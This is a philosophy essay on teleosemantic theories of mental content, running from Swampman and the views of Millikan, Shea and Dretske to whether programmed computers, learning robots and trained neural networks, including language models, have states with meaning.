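This is the disjunction problem again, a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks present dispositions alone fix content. It is most convincing for thoughts about particular people and substances. Joe Levine suggested that even if Swampman can't think about water, he might still think about watery stuff in general. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* denies that this follows from Levine's argument. Levine's suggestion also leaves Millikan's question unanswered, since a mirage might trigger the same state, and we would need a reason to call that an error.

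*Teleosemantics and Swampman* tries to show why it still seems natural to explain Swampman's behaviour by what he believes. The structure of Swampman's brain happens to match the layout of Davidson's house. A hiker might find a rock that happened to have the same layout and use it to find the bathroom, but the rock would not be a model of the house. Similarly, the match between Swampman's brain and the house can explain how he finds his way around, and for convenience we can talk as if he had beliefs about the house.

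If someone took Davidson to a planet slightly different from Earth, we could tell which of his judgements there were false, because his brain formed its models on Earth. We could not do this for Swampman. The paper concludes that Swampman's states are neither true nor false but, unlike Dretske, does not deny that he has experiences.

### Whether imaginary cases matter

David Papineau, whose own theory also makes content depend on history, accepts that Swampman fits our everyday idea of a thinker but denies that this refutes the theory. He treats the claim that representation depends on selection as a discovery about what actual representing systems have in common, like the chemists' discovery that water is H₂O. That discovery stands even though we can imagine a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. He grants that if the world contained many swampmen, selection would not be what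 representing systems have in common, but it contains none.

Peter Schulte objects that water and representation are not alike. The composition of water explains why it boils and freezes as it does, but what a brain state does now depends on its present structure, which Swampman shares, and not on how it came to be there. All actual representing systems could also have a history of selection without that history being what makes them represent, just as water covers 71% of the earth without that being what makes it water.

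Papineau replies that the theory has to explain why certain features occur together in many different systems, not how each system comes to have them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, swoop well and have large mouths or beaks. Each animal's genes explain its own features, but only similar selection explains why animals that aren't closely related have the same combination. He thinks representing systems also form a kind whose shared features are explained by similar selection. They have evolved separately many times, and they share abilities such as recognising an object in varied conditions and adjusting their responses through learning.

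Millikan also appeals to kinds. We can learn about people in general by studying a few, because they belong to one species whose genes are copies of earlier genes. Millikan argues that Swampman has no such connection to humanity, so human psychology doesn't apply to him. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that if Swampman fell off a cliff, he would fall just as a human would, because the laws of gravity apply to anything with mass. Millikan therefore has to explain why having thoughts is more like belonging to a species than like having a certain weight.

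Papineau's reply is much more satisfying for representation as a scientific category than for experience. If a thirsty traveller found a liquid that did everything water does, it wouldn't matter to her whether it was really water. But if someone were about to set fire to Swampman, it would matter very much whether he could feel pain, and the fact that swampmen don't exist seems irrelevant to whether he could.

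### Loosening the history

Nicholas Shea keeps history in the theory but accepts much more recent history. On his account, a system's function is to produce a certain outcome if it can do so from varied starting points or in spite of disturbances, and if producing that outcome has helped to explain why the system still does so. This can happen in three ways:

- Natural selection has favoured systems that produce the outcome. Shea includes selection of traits that people pass on culturally.
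- The individual has learned from feedback to produce it. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes her parent smile, making the parent smile becomes a function of her clapping.
- The outcome has helped an organism to stay alive, as when a bacterium swims away from a harmful chemical.

Shea also recognises functions that designers give to artefacts, but sets them aside because they depend on the designers' minds. He lists particular processes because Wright's general definition counts too many things as functions. For example, a leaking gas hose may keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the hose's function.

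These are functions of behaviour, whereas Dretske starts with the function of an internal state. Shea holds that a state represents a condition if its relation to that condition helps explain how the system produces the right outcome.

A simpler theory might leave out the past and count whatever a system reliably does as success. Shea tests this idea with two systems that form by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches just outside their path, so that they glance off its hand. On the simpler theory, Misser succeeds whenever it misses. Suppose a fault then makes Catcher behave like Misser. Catcher might now be failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one, and we can't tell which from its present dispositions. If catching objects was rewarded or helped Catcher survive, we can say that it is now failing.

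Appealing to future benefits instead of history would not help either. Almost anything a system does would benefit it in some circumstances, and a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why the system behaves as it does now.

Shea therefore accepts that a swamp creature's simple sensory and motor states have no content at first, but thinks they can gain it later. He imagines a swamp monkey that reaches for grapes and another that reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. Neither monkey is right or wrong when it first appears. Once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, both learning and survival help to explain why it keeps reaching for them. If an injury then causes it to reach to the right of the grapes, it is making a mistake.

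This improves on a theory that would deny content to a swamp creature even after a lifetime of learning. But Shea restricts the account to states simpler than beliefs and conscious experiences, and says that a swamp human might have conscious states and thoughts from the start. So he has not solved Dretske's version of the problem.

Dretske's own theory already lets Swampman acquire thoughts, since he can learn from reward as the rat did. But his eyes will never have an evolutionary history, so after 20 years he could have thousands of true beliefs about colours without ever having experienced one. Dretske could avoid this by letting Swampman's senses get systemic functions from helping him to survive, as Shea's account suggests. Swampman would then begin to see some time after arriving, perhaps after his eyes had helped him avoid a few falls. It is hard to believe that seeing could begin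 without a change in his brain to account for it.

### A copy is not a coincidence

Swampman resembles Davidson only by chance. If Davidson had known Greek, that would not have made the lightning produce a replica that seemed to know Greek. Suppose instead that a machine scans Davidson's body and builds a replica from the scan. This replica has its features because Davidson has them, and if he had known Greek, it would have had the corresponding brain structure.

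The dependence of a copy on its original is central to Millikan's theory of function. In her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, one thing is a reproduction of another in a certain respect if a causal process made it like the other in that respect, and would have made it correspondingly different had the other been different. Every printed copy of *Moby Dick* has the same first sentence for this reason. Functions can pass down a line of reproductions, but copying alone doesn't create them. To have a function, the new item must have the relevant feature partly because earlier items with that feature did something useful.

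The following example extends this idea to a trained brain and does not report Millikan's or Dretske's own views. In the trained rat, state C causes it to press a lever when a light comes on. Suppose a machine reads the connections in that rat's brain and changes an untrained rat's brain to match. The second rat presses the first time it sees the light. Reward connected C to pressing in the first rat because C indicated the light, and the machine copied that connection into the second. If the first rat had learned to press at a tone, the second would press at a tone too.

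So what C indicated in the first rat explains why C causes pressing in the second rat. By Millikan's standard, C in the second rat has inherited the function of indicating the light. If a fault in the eye produces C in the dark on the second rat's first day, C misrepresents the light as being on. In a rat that matched the second rat by chance, the same event would not yet be an error.

Dretske might still deny that the second rat has a belief, arguing, as he does with the moth, that what C indicated in other animals doesn't explain what this one does. But the second rat existed before the machine changed its brain, so this same rat would have lacked the habit if the first had never learned it. The dispute about whether selection can explain an individual's traits therefore doesn't arise here.

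Dretske can still say that the second rat has found out nothing for itself, but people also get many of their beliefs secondhand. The comparison is imperfect, because a listener usually has to understand and accept what she hears, and the rat did neither. Changes within a single animal provide a better argument. A rat's brain keeps replacing the proteins in its synapses, yet a habit can outlast many of these replacements. Millikan remarks that a man tomorrow will be "a sort of copy" of the man today. If an acquired function survives this kind of copying within one brain, it is hard to see why copying it into another brain should destroy it.

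Ordinary breeding passes on systemic functions but not acquired ones. The trained rat's pups inherit a visual system that evolved to provide information, but they don't inherit the habit of pressing. A machine that copied the whole rat would pass on both, since the copy's eyes would also be reproductions of eyes that selection had shaped. On this extension of Dretske's theory, the copy could see the light, while a physically identical rat created by a chance lightning strike could not.

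### Copied network weights

People already copy artificial neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise the Swampman question about large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because these did not evolve. They take from Shea the idea that content can come from learning and patterns of successful use instead of evolution. They don't ask what happens to that content when someone copies the network, so the following answer also extends these theories. It assumes that training can give a network's states indicator functions.

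Engineers usually train a network and then copy its weights to other computers, so most of the copies people use have never been through training themselves. If copying destroyed acquired functions, these copies would have none, even though they work only because of what training did to the original.

Copying a file meets Millikan's condition for reproduction, since changing a number in the original before copying would also change it in the copy. The copy also has its useful connections because those connections worked in training. So if the original's states acquired functions, the copy's states inherit them.

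This fits how we would describe a copy that goes wrong. Suppose training has given one state of a network the function of indicating red berries. Image data usually lists the amounts of red, green and blue at each point in that order, but some programs reverse it. If an engineer installs a copy of the network with such a program, blue berries will produce the state that used to indicate red ones. We would naturally say that the copy mistakes blue berries for red. It could not be mistaken if the state had no function in the copy.

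Shea allows a system's function to depend on what "it, or its ancestors" did. This fits files that people copy because they work well, but a computer may also back up a file every night whether or not the file works. On Millikan's view, the backup still inherits its functions, because the connections it preserves result from successful training.

A random number generator could in principle produce the same file as training. For a small network with a million 16-bit weights, the chance is about 1 in 10 to the power of 4.8 million. The two files would sort berries equally well, but on a historical theory only the trained one would represent anything when first run. If an engineer then kept the random file because it sorted berries well, its states could gain functions, but these would be conventional because they would depend on her purposes.

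Dretske's requirement that thoughts come from the individual's own learning is harder to apply to networks than to rats. Engineers often train a large network by running many copies at once on different data and combining the adjustments. If each copy is a separate individual, then no individual learned everything that the finished weights contain. It makes more sense to treat the set of weights, as it changes during training, as the individual. A later copy then continues the same history.

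## Programmed computers and the case for machines that learn

Most computers do what their programmers designed them to do and have never learned anything. In *Machines and the mental*, Dretske (1985) admits that he can't speak Turkish or recognise a nasturtium, but says these gaps don't affect his standing as a thinking being. He thinks even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential. Their symbols mean something to us, but that meaning doesn't influence what the machines do.

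### Meaning that does no work

Dretske gives the example of a dog that police have trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in luggage. A brain state that occurs when marijuana is near makes the tail move. The handler sees the wagging and comes to believe that there is marijuana in the bag, but Dretske denies that the dog believes this. Beckermann quotes his reason in the German reply *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding meaning as the mark of the mental", 1989): "it isn't this content that wags the tail". Dretske thinks that when he smells marijuana himself and wags a finger to signal it, the meaning of his brain state does help produce the movement.

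Dretske puts computers in the same class as the dog. Pressing 7 on a calculator produces a pattern of voltages that means seven to you. The circuits respond to the voltages, and would respond the same way if the keys had different labels.

Dretske argues that a meaning can produce a movement, though this may seem odd because meanings are abstract. The difference in weight between a basketball and a bowling ball is also abstract, he says, yet it tips a balance. In his doorbell example, a person who has encountered the correlation between ringing and visitors gets up when the bell rings, while someone who hasn't may hear the same sound and stay seated. The correlation therefore helps explain how the first person's brain handles the sound.

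But the dog has also encountered a correlation. In training, wagging presumably brought a reward only when the bag contained marijuana. By the standard of the doorbell, what the dog's brain state indicates helps explain why its tail moves. Three years later, *Explaining Behavior* credited a conditioned rat with at least a proto-belief, and it is hard to see how Dretske could then have denied one to the dog. If so, the distinction he was looking for in 1985 is between things that learn, including both dogs and us, and things that don't.

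### The vending machine

In *Minds, machines, and money*, Dretske (1998) illustrates the same problem with a vending machine. A coin makes the machine release a drink because of its size, shape and density, not its value. A worthless metal disc with the same physical properties would work just as well. A coin's value depends on facts outside the coin, such as what people will accept in payment. The content of a belief also depends on facts outside the head, so it may seem as irrelevant to what we do as a coin's value is to what the machine does.

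The distinction between triggering and structuring causes offers a solution. The coin's value doesn't trigger the release of the drink, but it helps explain why the manufacturer built a machine that responds to discs of that size. If those coins had been worthless, she would have made it respond to something else.

This isn't enough to give the machine thoughts, because the coin's value affects how the machine is built only through the manufacturer's beliefs. If she wrongly thought that some brass token was legal tender, she might build a machine that accepted it, and the token's real value wouldn't explain why. A false belief can't take the place of the facts when a rat learns, because if pressing in the light had never brought food, no reward would have connected the rat's visual state to pressing.

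The contrast is less sharp when engineers work by trial and error. A manufacturer might test twenty mechanisms and keep the one that took the most money. The facts about coins would determine the design even if all her beliefs about coins were wrong. This looks rather like learning that happens outside the machine, though the mechanism still serves her purposes.

### A recipe for a thought

In *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske (1993) argues that a system that has thoughts and behaves sensibly is intelligent only if its thoughts explain its behaviour. A lift with true beliefs about the weather would be no more intelligent for having them if they made no difference to where it stopped. On Dretske's account, a state comes to influence behaviour in the required way by acquiring its meaning through the system's own interactions with its surroundings.

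In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, first published in 1994, Dretske (2000) considers how someone might build such a system. He wants a list of ingredients, none of which already has a mind, and instructions for combining them. He doesn't intend the title quite literally, since someone can understand a device but be too clumsy to build it, and his son once assembled a television from a kit without learning how televisions work.

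Dretske's first ingredient can be found in an ordinary compass, whose needle indicates magnetic north whether or not anyone reads it. *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, sets out the argument he builds on this. If polar bears live around magnetic north, it doesn't follow that the needle indicates where they live, since it would not turn if they moved. Philosophers call a context intensional if swapping one description of a thing for another can turn a truth into a falsehood. Reports of belief are intensional, and so are reports of what a compass indicates. Dretske concludes from this that the compass has original intentionality, or original meaning, in that it is about something without our help.

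The inference from intensionality to being about something is doubtful. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, and seven is the number of days in a week. But nine is not necessarily greater than the number of days in a week, because people could have adopted a ten-day week. This context is intensional too, yet the number nine isn't about anything. The recipe doesn't need the inference, though, only a relation that involves no mind and that connects a state with one condition rather than another that happens to accompany it.

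Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality IV* says Dretske holds that original intentionality is "woven into the fabric of the universe". If so, even a compass has it, and it can't be what distinguishes a mind from a compass. When a nearby magnet pulls the needle aside, the needle no longer indicates north, and we call this an error only because people use compasses to find north. The second ingredient is therefore a natural function, which makes error possible without users. For the system to have thoughts, the builder must also let it learn, as the rat did.

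Dretske adds that some things can be made only by certain makers. Anyone with the right equipment could print a perfect match for a $100 bill, but it would be a forgery, because only certain authorities can make money. Similarly, a circuit that happened to match one that had learned would be no more a thinker than Swampman. But no law or authority restricts a history of learning to animals.

Taken together, the four papers support an argument in six steps:

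1. A machine thinks only if some of its states have original meaning.
2. It acts on its thoughts only if what they mean helps to explain what it does.
3. In a computer that people have merely programmed, the states get both their meaning and their effects from people's decisions.
4. So a computer of this kind has no thoughts to act on.
5. Learning can give a state a natural function, and it gives the state control of behaviour because of what the state indicates.
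6. So a machine that learned in this way could have thoughts and act on them.

The second step is the same demand that led Dretske to deny that the moth dives because of a belief.

### Searle's room

John Searle, another American philosopher, had already argued for something close to the fourth step. In a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside send him Chinese characters. He finds their shapes in the book and sends back the characters the rules prescribe. To the people outside, the answers seem to come from a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by following such rules.

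Many philosophers reject this conclusion. *Robot Intentionality III* explains that Margaret Boden finds some rudimentary understanding in the room, and that Ned Block thinks the man may unknowingly be running a second system that understands Chinese. Dretske accepts Searle's point and asks, as a builder would, what we would have to add to the rules.

Searle doubts that adding to the program could help, partly because he thinks that what a circuit computes depends on an observer. For example, a circuit's output voltage might be high only when both its inputs are high. If we read a high voltage as "true", the circuit computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are. If we read a low voltage as "true", the same circuit computes "or", because its output is true when at least one input is. The circuit's physical properties don't determine which reading to use.

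Dretske can agree about this circuit and still say that indication doesn't depend on a reader. If a sensor's voltage is high only when a room is hot, the voltage depends on the heat however we label it. He admits that we choose which background conditions to hold fixed, which somewhat weakens this reply, but we have much less freedom in that choice than in choosing between "and" and "or".

Searle also considered giving the computer cameras and motors. Some of the symbols reaching the man in the room would then come from a camera, but he would understand these no better than the others. Dretske never claimed that each part of a thinking system must understand what it handles (no single cell in the rat's brain understands that the light is on), so this argument is less convincing against him.

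Searle and Dretske both deny that running a program is enough for thought, but they disagree about what else is needed. Searle thinks that brains produce meaning through their own causal powers, and that other hardware would need equivalent powers. Dretske thinks that two machines could run the same program on the same hardware and only one of them think, because only one had learned from its surroundings. So Searle should accept that a brain formed by chance, like Swampman's, has thoughts, and Dretske should deny it.

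### Whether people respond to meaning

Beckermann's objection is that Dretske's 1985 requirement would exclude people as well. He begins with the form of causal claims. A burning match sets fire to a haystack because the match has a certain property and stands in a certain relation to the hay. If a symbol's meaning made a person act, there should likewise be a law of the form

P(x) & R(x, A) → H(A),

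where P is the property of meaning that something is on fire, R is the relation of being perceived by person A, and H is shouting "Fire!". By this law, A would shout at every natural sign of fire and at every sentence with that meaning in any language, including languages A had never heard. No one is like that.

We could restrict the law to one type of symbol, such as the English sentence "It's burning". But for the sentence's meaning to matter, it must also be true that A would not have shouted if the sentence had meant something else. Beckermann rejects this claim as well, using the example of a dog called Hasso. Hasso's owner used to ring a bell whenever there was a full bowl in the kitchen, but now rings it whenever it rains instead. The bell's meaning has changed, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen when he hears it. Beckermann concludes that both people and dogs respond to the symbol,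 in a way that depends on what they take it to mean.

This is a good objection to the way Dretske put his view in 1985, when he wrote as if the meaning of a sign could itself set off a movement. It is weaker once he introduces structuring causes, because what the bell means today no longer has to explain why Hasso runs today. As in Dretske's answer to Baker, what the sound used to indicate explains why it now sends Hasso to the kitchen, even on the day when the owner changes the rule. If the bell had never gone with food, Hasso would probably have stayed where he was.

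Beckermann's own account requires less history and more flexibility. If Hasso is already in the kitchen when the bell rings, he may turn round. If the door is shut, he may climb out of a window and come back in through the garden, or whine at his owner. If he isn't hungry, he may go on dozing. Because no single response to the bell covers all these cases, Beckermann says that Hasso has learned to connect the bell with the fact that there is a full bowl in the kitchen. On this view, understanding a symbol normally means forming the corresponding belief when one perceives it.

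Beckermann sees no reason in principle why a machine could not do this. Suppose a robot with a camera goes into state Z when it sees a full bowl, and Z guides its behaviour as a belief would. If the robot can learn to go into Z when it hears the bell as well, it understands the bell. Beckermann takes Z to represent the full bowl because the robot's perception normally produces Z when, and only when, a full bowl is in view. This is close to Dretske's notion of indication, except that Beckermann leaves room for error by appealing to normal conditions rather than to a function. He applies his analysis of understanding only to external symbols. It would be circular to say that someone understands a belief by forming a second belief with the same content, so he leaves open what responding to the meaning of one's own belief would involve.

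### States loaded in advance

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) raises a further objection while accepting nearly all of Dretske's theory. It distinguishes between a system acquiring a new state that represents something and an existing state coming to represent something. Dretske's argument requires only the second. Engineers could therefore build a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular meanings, and predict those meanings.

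Imagine a robot that leaves the factory with a connection between a state C, which occurs when its camera detects a green lamp marking a charging point, and movements towards the lamp. The robot also has a learning mechanism that strengthens or weakens this connection depending on whether the robot finds power. On its first day, the robot drives to a lamp because its designers wired it that way. After a month, its success in finding power also helps to explain why C still makes it drive to lamps.

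The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows how this could be true even if nothing in the robot changes. Suppose the engineers set the connection to its full strength of 1, and let αβ = 0.3 as before. Each time the robot finds power, the change is 0.3 × (1 − 1) = 0. If the charging points had been dead, the first failure would have changed the strength by 0.3 × (0 − 1) = −0.3, to 0.7, and after ten failures it would have been about 0.03. So the robot's wiring stays the same for the whole month because the robot has found power at the green lamps.

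Whether C now represents the lamp depends on whether learning must create a connection or can just keep an existing one in place. In all of Dretske's standard cases, learning creates the connection. But on Rupert's reading, he also lets reward make a chick's instinctive pecking express a belief, and it would be arbitrary to allow this for chicks and not for robots. If he accepts it for robots, builders can skip the long period in which a machine discovers by accident what works.

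He could still require interaction. A robot that stayed in its box would have the same wiring but no thoughts about lamps. The same is true of a robot whose connection was fixed whatever happened. The robot in the example would lose its habit in a town where green lamps marked car parks, so "destined" means only that the engineers have predicted well where the machine will work.

### Dennett's coin detector

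Daniel Dennett questions whether anything has original meaning, machines included. In a paper he first circulated in 1986, he describes an American vending machine with a device that accepts quarters (25-cent coins). Inserting a quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q. Some worthless discs also produce Q, and we call these cases mistakes because the owners want the device to detect quarters.

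Someone takes the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 would pass as quarters in a standard vending machine, because American mints struck them from the same metal stock. Once a drinks company there is using the machine, the state it enters when it accepts a coin is correct if the coin is a quarter-balboa and mistaken if it is an American quarter.

After ten years of accepting quarters, the machine accepts its first balboa in Panama. Dennett says that what this means depends on whether someone chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas. If it arrived there by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing. He considers adding a counter that already stands at 1,435,792 coins, and suggests that even this sort of memory would not reveal a deeper fact about what the state means.

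Dretske could agree with all of this, because the vending machine's function is conventional. He and Dennett disagree about Jones, a man taken to a planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. When Jones sees one and thinks "horse", Dretske holds that there is a fact about whether his thought is false. Dennett thinks we should interpret Jones by the same practical rules we use for the vending machine.

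Dennett also imagines that you want to live in the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to sleep in a capsule until 2401. To protect the capsule, you build a robot that can look for energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Because all its goals come from yours, we may be tempted to say that any meaning its states have is only derived. Dennett argues that the meaning of our own states would then be derived too, since natural selection built us in much the same way, as survival machines for our genes.

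However, the robot's designer has thoughts, unlike natural selection. Dretske's recipe rules out only ingredients that already have minds, so meaning can come from natural selection without being borrowed from anyone.

This answers the claim that our meaning is derived, but not Dennett's doubt that there are deeper facts about meaning. Dretske's theory can leave it unclear when a rat's state gains its function, and whether a bird's state means monarchs or anything that looks like them. Dretske can say that Jones differs from the vending machine because Jones's own dealings with the new animals may gradually change what his thoughts are about, while the meaning of the machine's states changes when its owner decides to use it differently. That difference is real, but it doesn't determine exactly when Jones stops being wrong.

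On Dretske's theory, the sleeping owner's robot could have original meaning, which weakens it as an example for Dennett's purpose. Suppose that in its second century the robot learns to climb when the sky turns yellow, because yellow skies have come before floods. The owner, who is asleep, never knew about yellow skies and can't assign a function to anything. The owner did decide that avoiding damage would count as success, but an experimenter also decides when a rat will get food, and Dretske doesn't conclude from this that the rat's state has a conventional function.

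### What kind of machine would qualify

Dretske's objection to computers therefore isn't that they are made of silicon or that people make them. A machine could qualify if some of its states depended on its surroundings, things could go better or worse for it, and its successes and failures determined which states controlled which movements.

Very simple machines come close to this. In 1951, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter described a circuit for the small wheeled robots he had built, which steered towards moderate light. After a whistle had accompanied the light often enough, a robot with this circuit would also respond to the whistle. This is classical conditioning, and if Lockery and Stich are right that the type of conditioning makes no difference to Dretske's scheme, the state that registered the whistle had acquired a function. Few people would say the robot believed anything.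 Its circuit could connect only one signal with one response, so it had none of Hasso's ways of getting to the kitchen and no current wants for the signal to combine with. A machine with both would be a much better candidate for belief.

Even that machine might have no experiences. For Dretske, an experience requires a natural systemic function, but a robot's camera gets its function from its makers. The robot could learn that a green lamp means power, and so acquire a thought about the lamp, without ever having a visual experience of it.

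## Trained neural networks: evolved, learned or designed functions

Grey Walter's circuit could learn a single connection, whereas the neural networks in current AI systems have billions of weights. Engineers choose a task, examples and a way of scoring the network's output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights without anyone choosing their individual values. If learning can give a machine's states natural functions, as Dretske's argument implies, these networks are an obvious place to look for such functions.

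### Gradient descent and recruitment

The usual procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Consider a network with a single weight w, which multiplies its input to give its output. The input is 1 and the output should be 1, so the network falls short by 1 − w. If the error is half the square of this shortfall, the slope of the error is −(1 − w). With a learning rate of 0.5, each step of training changes the weight by

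Δw = 0.5 × (1 − w).

Starting from 0, the weight rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After two steps, the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.03.

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with αβ = 0.5 and λ = 1, so a network that sums several inputs can also show blocking, in which a new input gains very little weight if the others already bring the output close to its target.

A weight changes only if its input is present when the error occurs, so what the input depends on helps to explain what it comes to control, as in the rat's training. But the rat already had a visual system that indicated the light, and reward changed only what its state C did. In most networks, training also changes what the internal states between input and output respond to.

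In a slightly larger network, an internal state responds to redness with strength u₁ and to roundness with strength u₂, and drives the output with strength v. All three strengths start at 0.5. The output should be 1 for red things and 0 for everything else.

The first example is red but not round. The state reaches 0.5 and the output 0.25, which is 0.75 too low. Gradient descent raises v and u₁ by 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.19 each. It does not change u₂ because the example is not round. The second example is round but not red. The state again reaches 0.5 and the output is 0.34 when it should be 0, so gradient descent lowers u₂ to about 0.38. After two examples the state responds almost twice as strongly to redness (0.69) as to roundness (0.38), although it responded equally to both at first.

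At each step, the change in v is proportional to how strongly the state responded, and the changes in u₁ and u₂ are proportional to v. So the state gains control partly because of what it responds to, and becomes a better indicator of redness partly because it already has some control. Each change depends only on strengths that existed just before it, so the process is not circular, though it resembles the circle that Lynne Rudder Baker found in Dretske's account. Dretske could still claim that what a state indicated helps to explain what it now does, but he would have to give up the idea that an indicator exists first and reward then recruits it.

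In this example the trainer supplies the correct output, a method called supervised learning. Nobody showed the rat the correct response, so it had to press the lever by chance before reward could have any effect. In reinforcement learning, which is closer to the rat's case, the network tries an output, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat outputs that led to good scores.

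Patrick Butlin argued in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024) that systems trained by either supervised or reinforcement learning meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because they have learned to give selected outputs in response to inputs. He nevertheless counts only the reinforcement learners as agents, because they learn to exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs, as a chess player gives up a pawn to open a line. A network that has learned only to label photographs has no such effects to exploit, since its label for one photograph doesn't change the next.

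### Learned, evolved or designed

The main reason to call a trained network's functions learned is that its own successes and failures shaped it. The network also existed before it had these functions, if we treat its set of weights as an individual that changes over time. We can therefore say what this network would have been like with different training. It is harder to say what a particular moth would have been like if its ancestors had undergone different selection.

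In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) compare training to natural selection instead. Weights that reduce the error persist, as traits that increase fitness do. They grant that mutations are random while gradient descent calculates which way to change the weights, but they think both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That may be enough for a theory like Millikan's, on which selection and learning can both supply functions. For Dretske, it matters whether training is selection or learning, because on his view an evolved function doesn't make a state a belief.

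Companies usually stop adjusting a network's main weights before they release it. Losing the ability to learn doesn't turn the network's earlier learning into evolution, though it does make the network look more like the moth, which goes on reacting as its history built it to. After brain surgery in 1953, the American Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he still had beliefs he had acquired before it. But a frozen network won't change its habits when they stop working, and the rat's ability to do so helped make it a good candidate for belief.

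Some training methods don't fit well as either evolution or individual learning. In 2017 researchers at the AI company OpenAI made many randomly altered copies of a network, scored each one, and moved the network's weights towards those of the copies that did better. The random variation is like evolution, but a single set of weights persists and improves, as an individual does. An animal's own history is distinct from that of its species, whereas the network has a single training history that could be called either.

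Third, the functions may be conventional, because people choose the goal. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three possible sources for an AI system's functions: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system itself, and the purpose of the system and its users taken together. They don't choose between them.

But people also set the goal when they train an animal in a Skinner box. Cappelen and Dever mention wasps trained with sugar to fly towards the smell of explosives. Only the trainers want to find landmines, but the smell comes to control the wasps' flight because it was paired with sugar. On Dretske's account, this gives the wasp's internal state a natural function, whatever the trainers intended.

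A network's designers decide even what counts as success, whereas the wasps' trainers didn't decide that sugar would be rewarding. An experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954 makes this difference look less important. Their rats learned to press a lever for a pulse of current to the brain, even though the experimenters had replaced food with something no wild rat had ever worked for. But the pulse acted on a brain that evolution had equipped to learn from reward, so the example doesn't remove the difference altogether.

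A better test is whether the facts shape the system directly, as they did the trained rat, or only through someone's beliefs, as with Dretske's vending machine. Cappelen and Dever imagine two loan programs that differ in this way. Programmers trained the first, SmartCredit, to reproduce scores that human assessors had given to past customers. If the assessors wrongly thought that left-handed people were bad risks, SmartCredit would learn to mark them down. Its states would track what assessors say about customers. The second program learned from records of who had repaid. Beliefs about left-handed people would not affect it, so there is a stronger case that its states have the natural function of indicating who will repay.

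Cappelen and Dever then change the second program's training. It first learns to avoid loans that people won't repay, then to avoid the costliest failures. Suppose that in 100 applications it used to make five mistakes, which cost the bank £200,000, and now makes nine, which cost £30,000. It has got worse if its verdicts are still about whether people will repay, but better if they are now about costly failures. In a final version, the program's only feedback is reports on the bank's overall financial health. It does well, but its makers no longer know what feature of an application it looks for.

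We could say that the network looks for loans that will improve the bank's health, since its makers trained it to find them. Cappelen and Dever reply that a human adviser who said this when asked about his method would be holding something back, because he must be looking for some other feature, and looking for it because it helps the bank. Their reply fits Dretske's theory well, because a state in the network can't easily get its function from the makers' intentions when they can't say what the state indicates.

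Cappelen and Dever instead suggest interpreting AI systems in whatever way gives people the most knowledge, so what a system is about can change with the interpreters' aims. In Dretske's terms, this would make the system's function conventional, as when a new owner decides to use a barometer to measure altitude.

| How the state gets its job | Example | Kind of function, on Dretske's theory |
|---|---|---|
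| An engineer writes the rule | A calculator circuit that responds to the 7 key | Conventional |
| Training rewards agreement with people's verdicts | SmartCredit | Learned, but concerned with the verdicts |
| Training rewards success with what actually happens | The loan program trained on repayments | Learned, and concerned with what happens |
| The procedure favours the best of many random variants | The network OpenAI trained in 2017 | Between evolved and learned |

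### Does a language model have functions concerning the world?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Given part of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Gradient descent then makes the token that actually came next more probable. As Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, many models go through a further stage. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as rewards for the language model.

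In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with prediction by imagining an octopus that taps an underwater cable through which two islanders exchange messages. The octopus learns which signals usually follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders convincingly. Bender and Koller think it still wouldn't know what "coconut" refers to, because it has encountered only signals.

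Dretske's strict notion of indication supports them. A state that occurs when a passage is about coconuts may indicate that the word is there, or that someone wrote it. It doesn't indicate coconuts, because people write about coconuts when none are near, and about things that don't exist. Williams points out that even a looser notion of information has trouble here, since words so often occur when the things they name are absent.

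According to Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Butlin took the same side in 2021, though he has since changed his view. Butlin thought that predicting text is a task about relations between words. Grindrod also argues that a model trained on a rich artificial language whose words referred to nothing would probably still learn to continue texts in that language well. So success at prediction can't by itself show that a model's states have functions concerning the world.

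Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. A model that represented some physics would be better at continuing a physics textbook. Training would then favour states that track physical facts, much as selection for catching food favoured frogs that detect moving things. This is possible, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has such states. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the positions of planets accurately. When they trained it further to output the forces between the planets, its outputs didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, so it had apparently learned to predict orbits in some other way.

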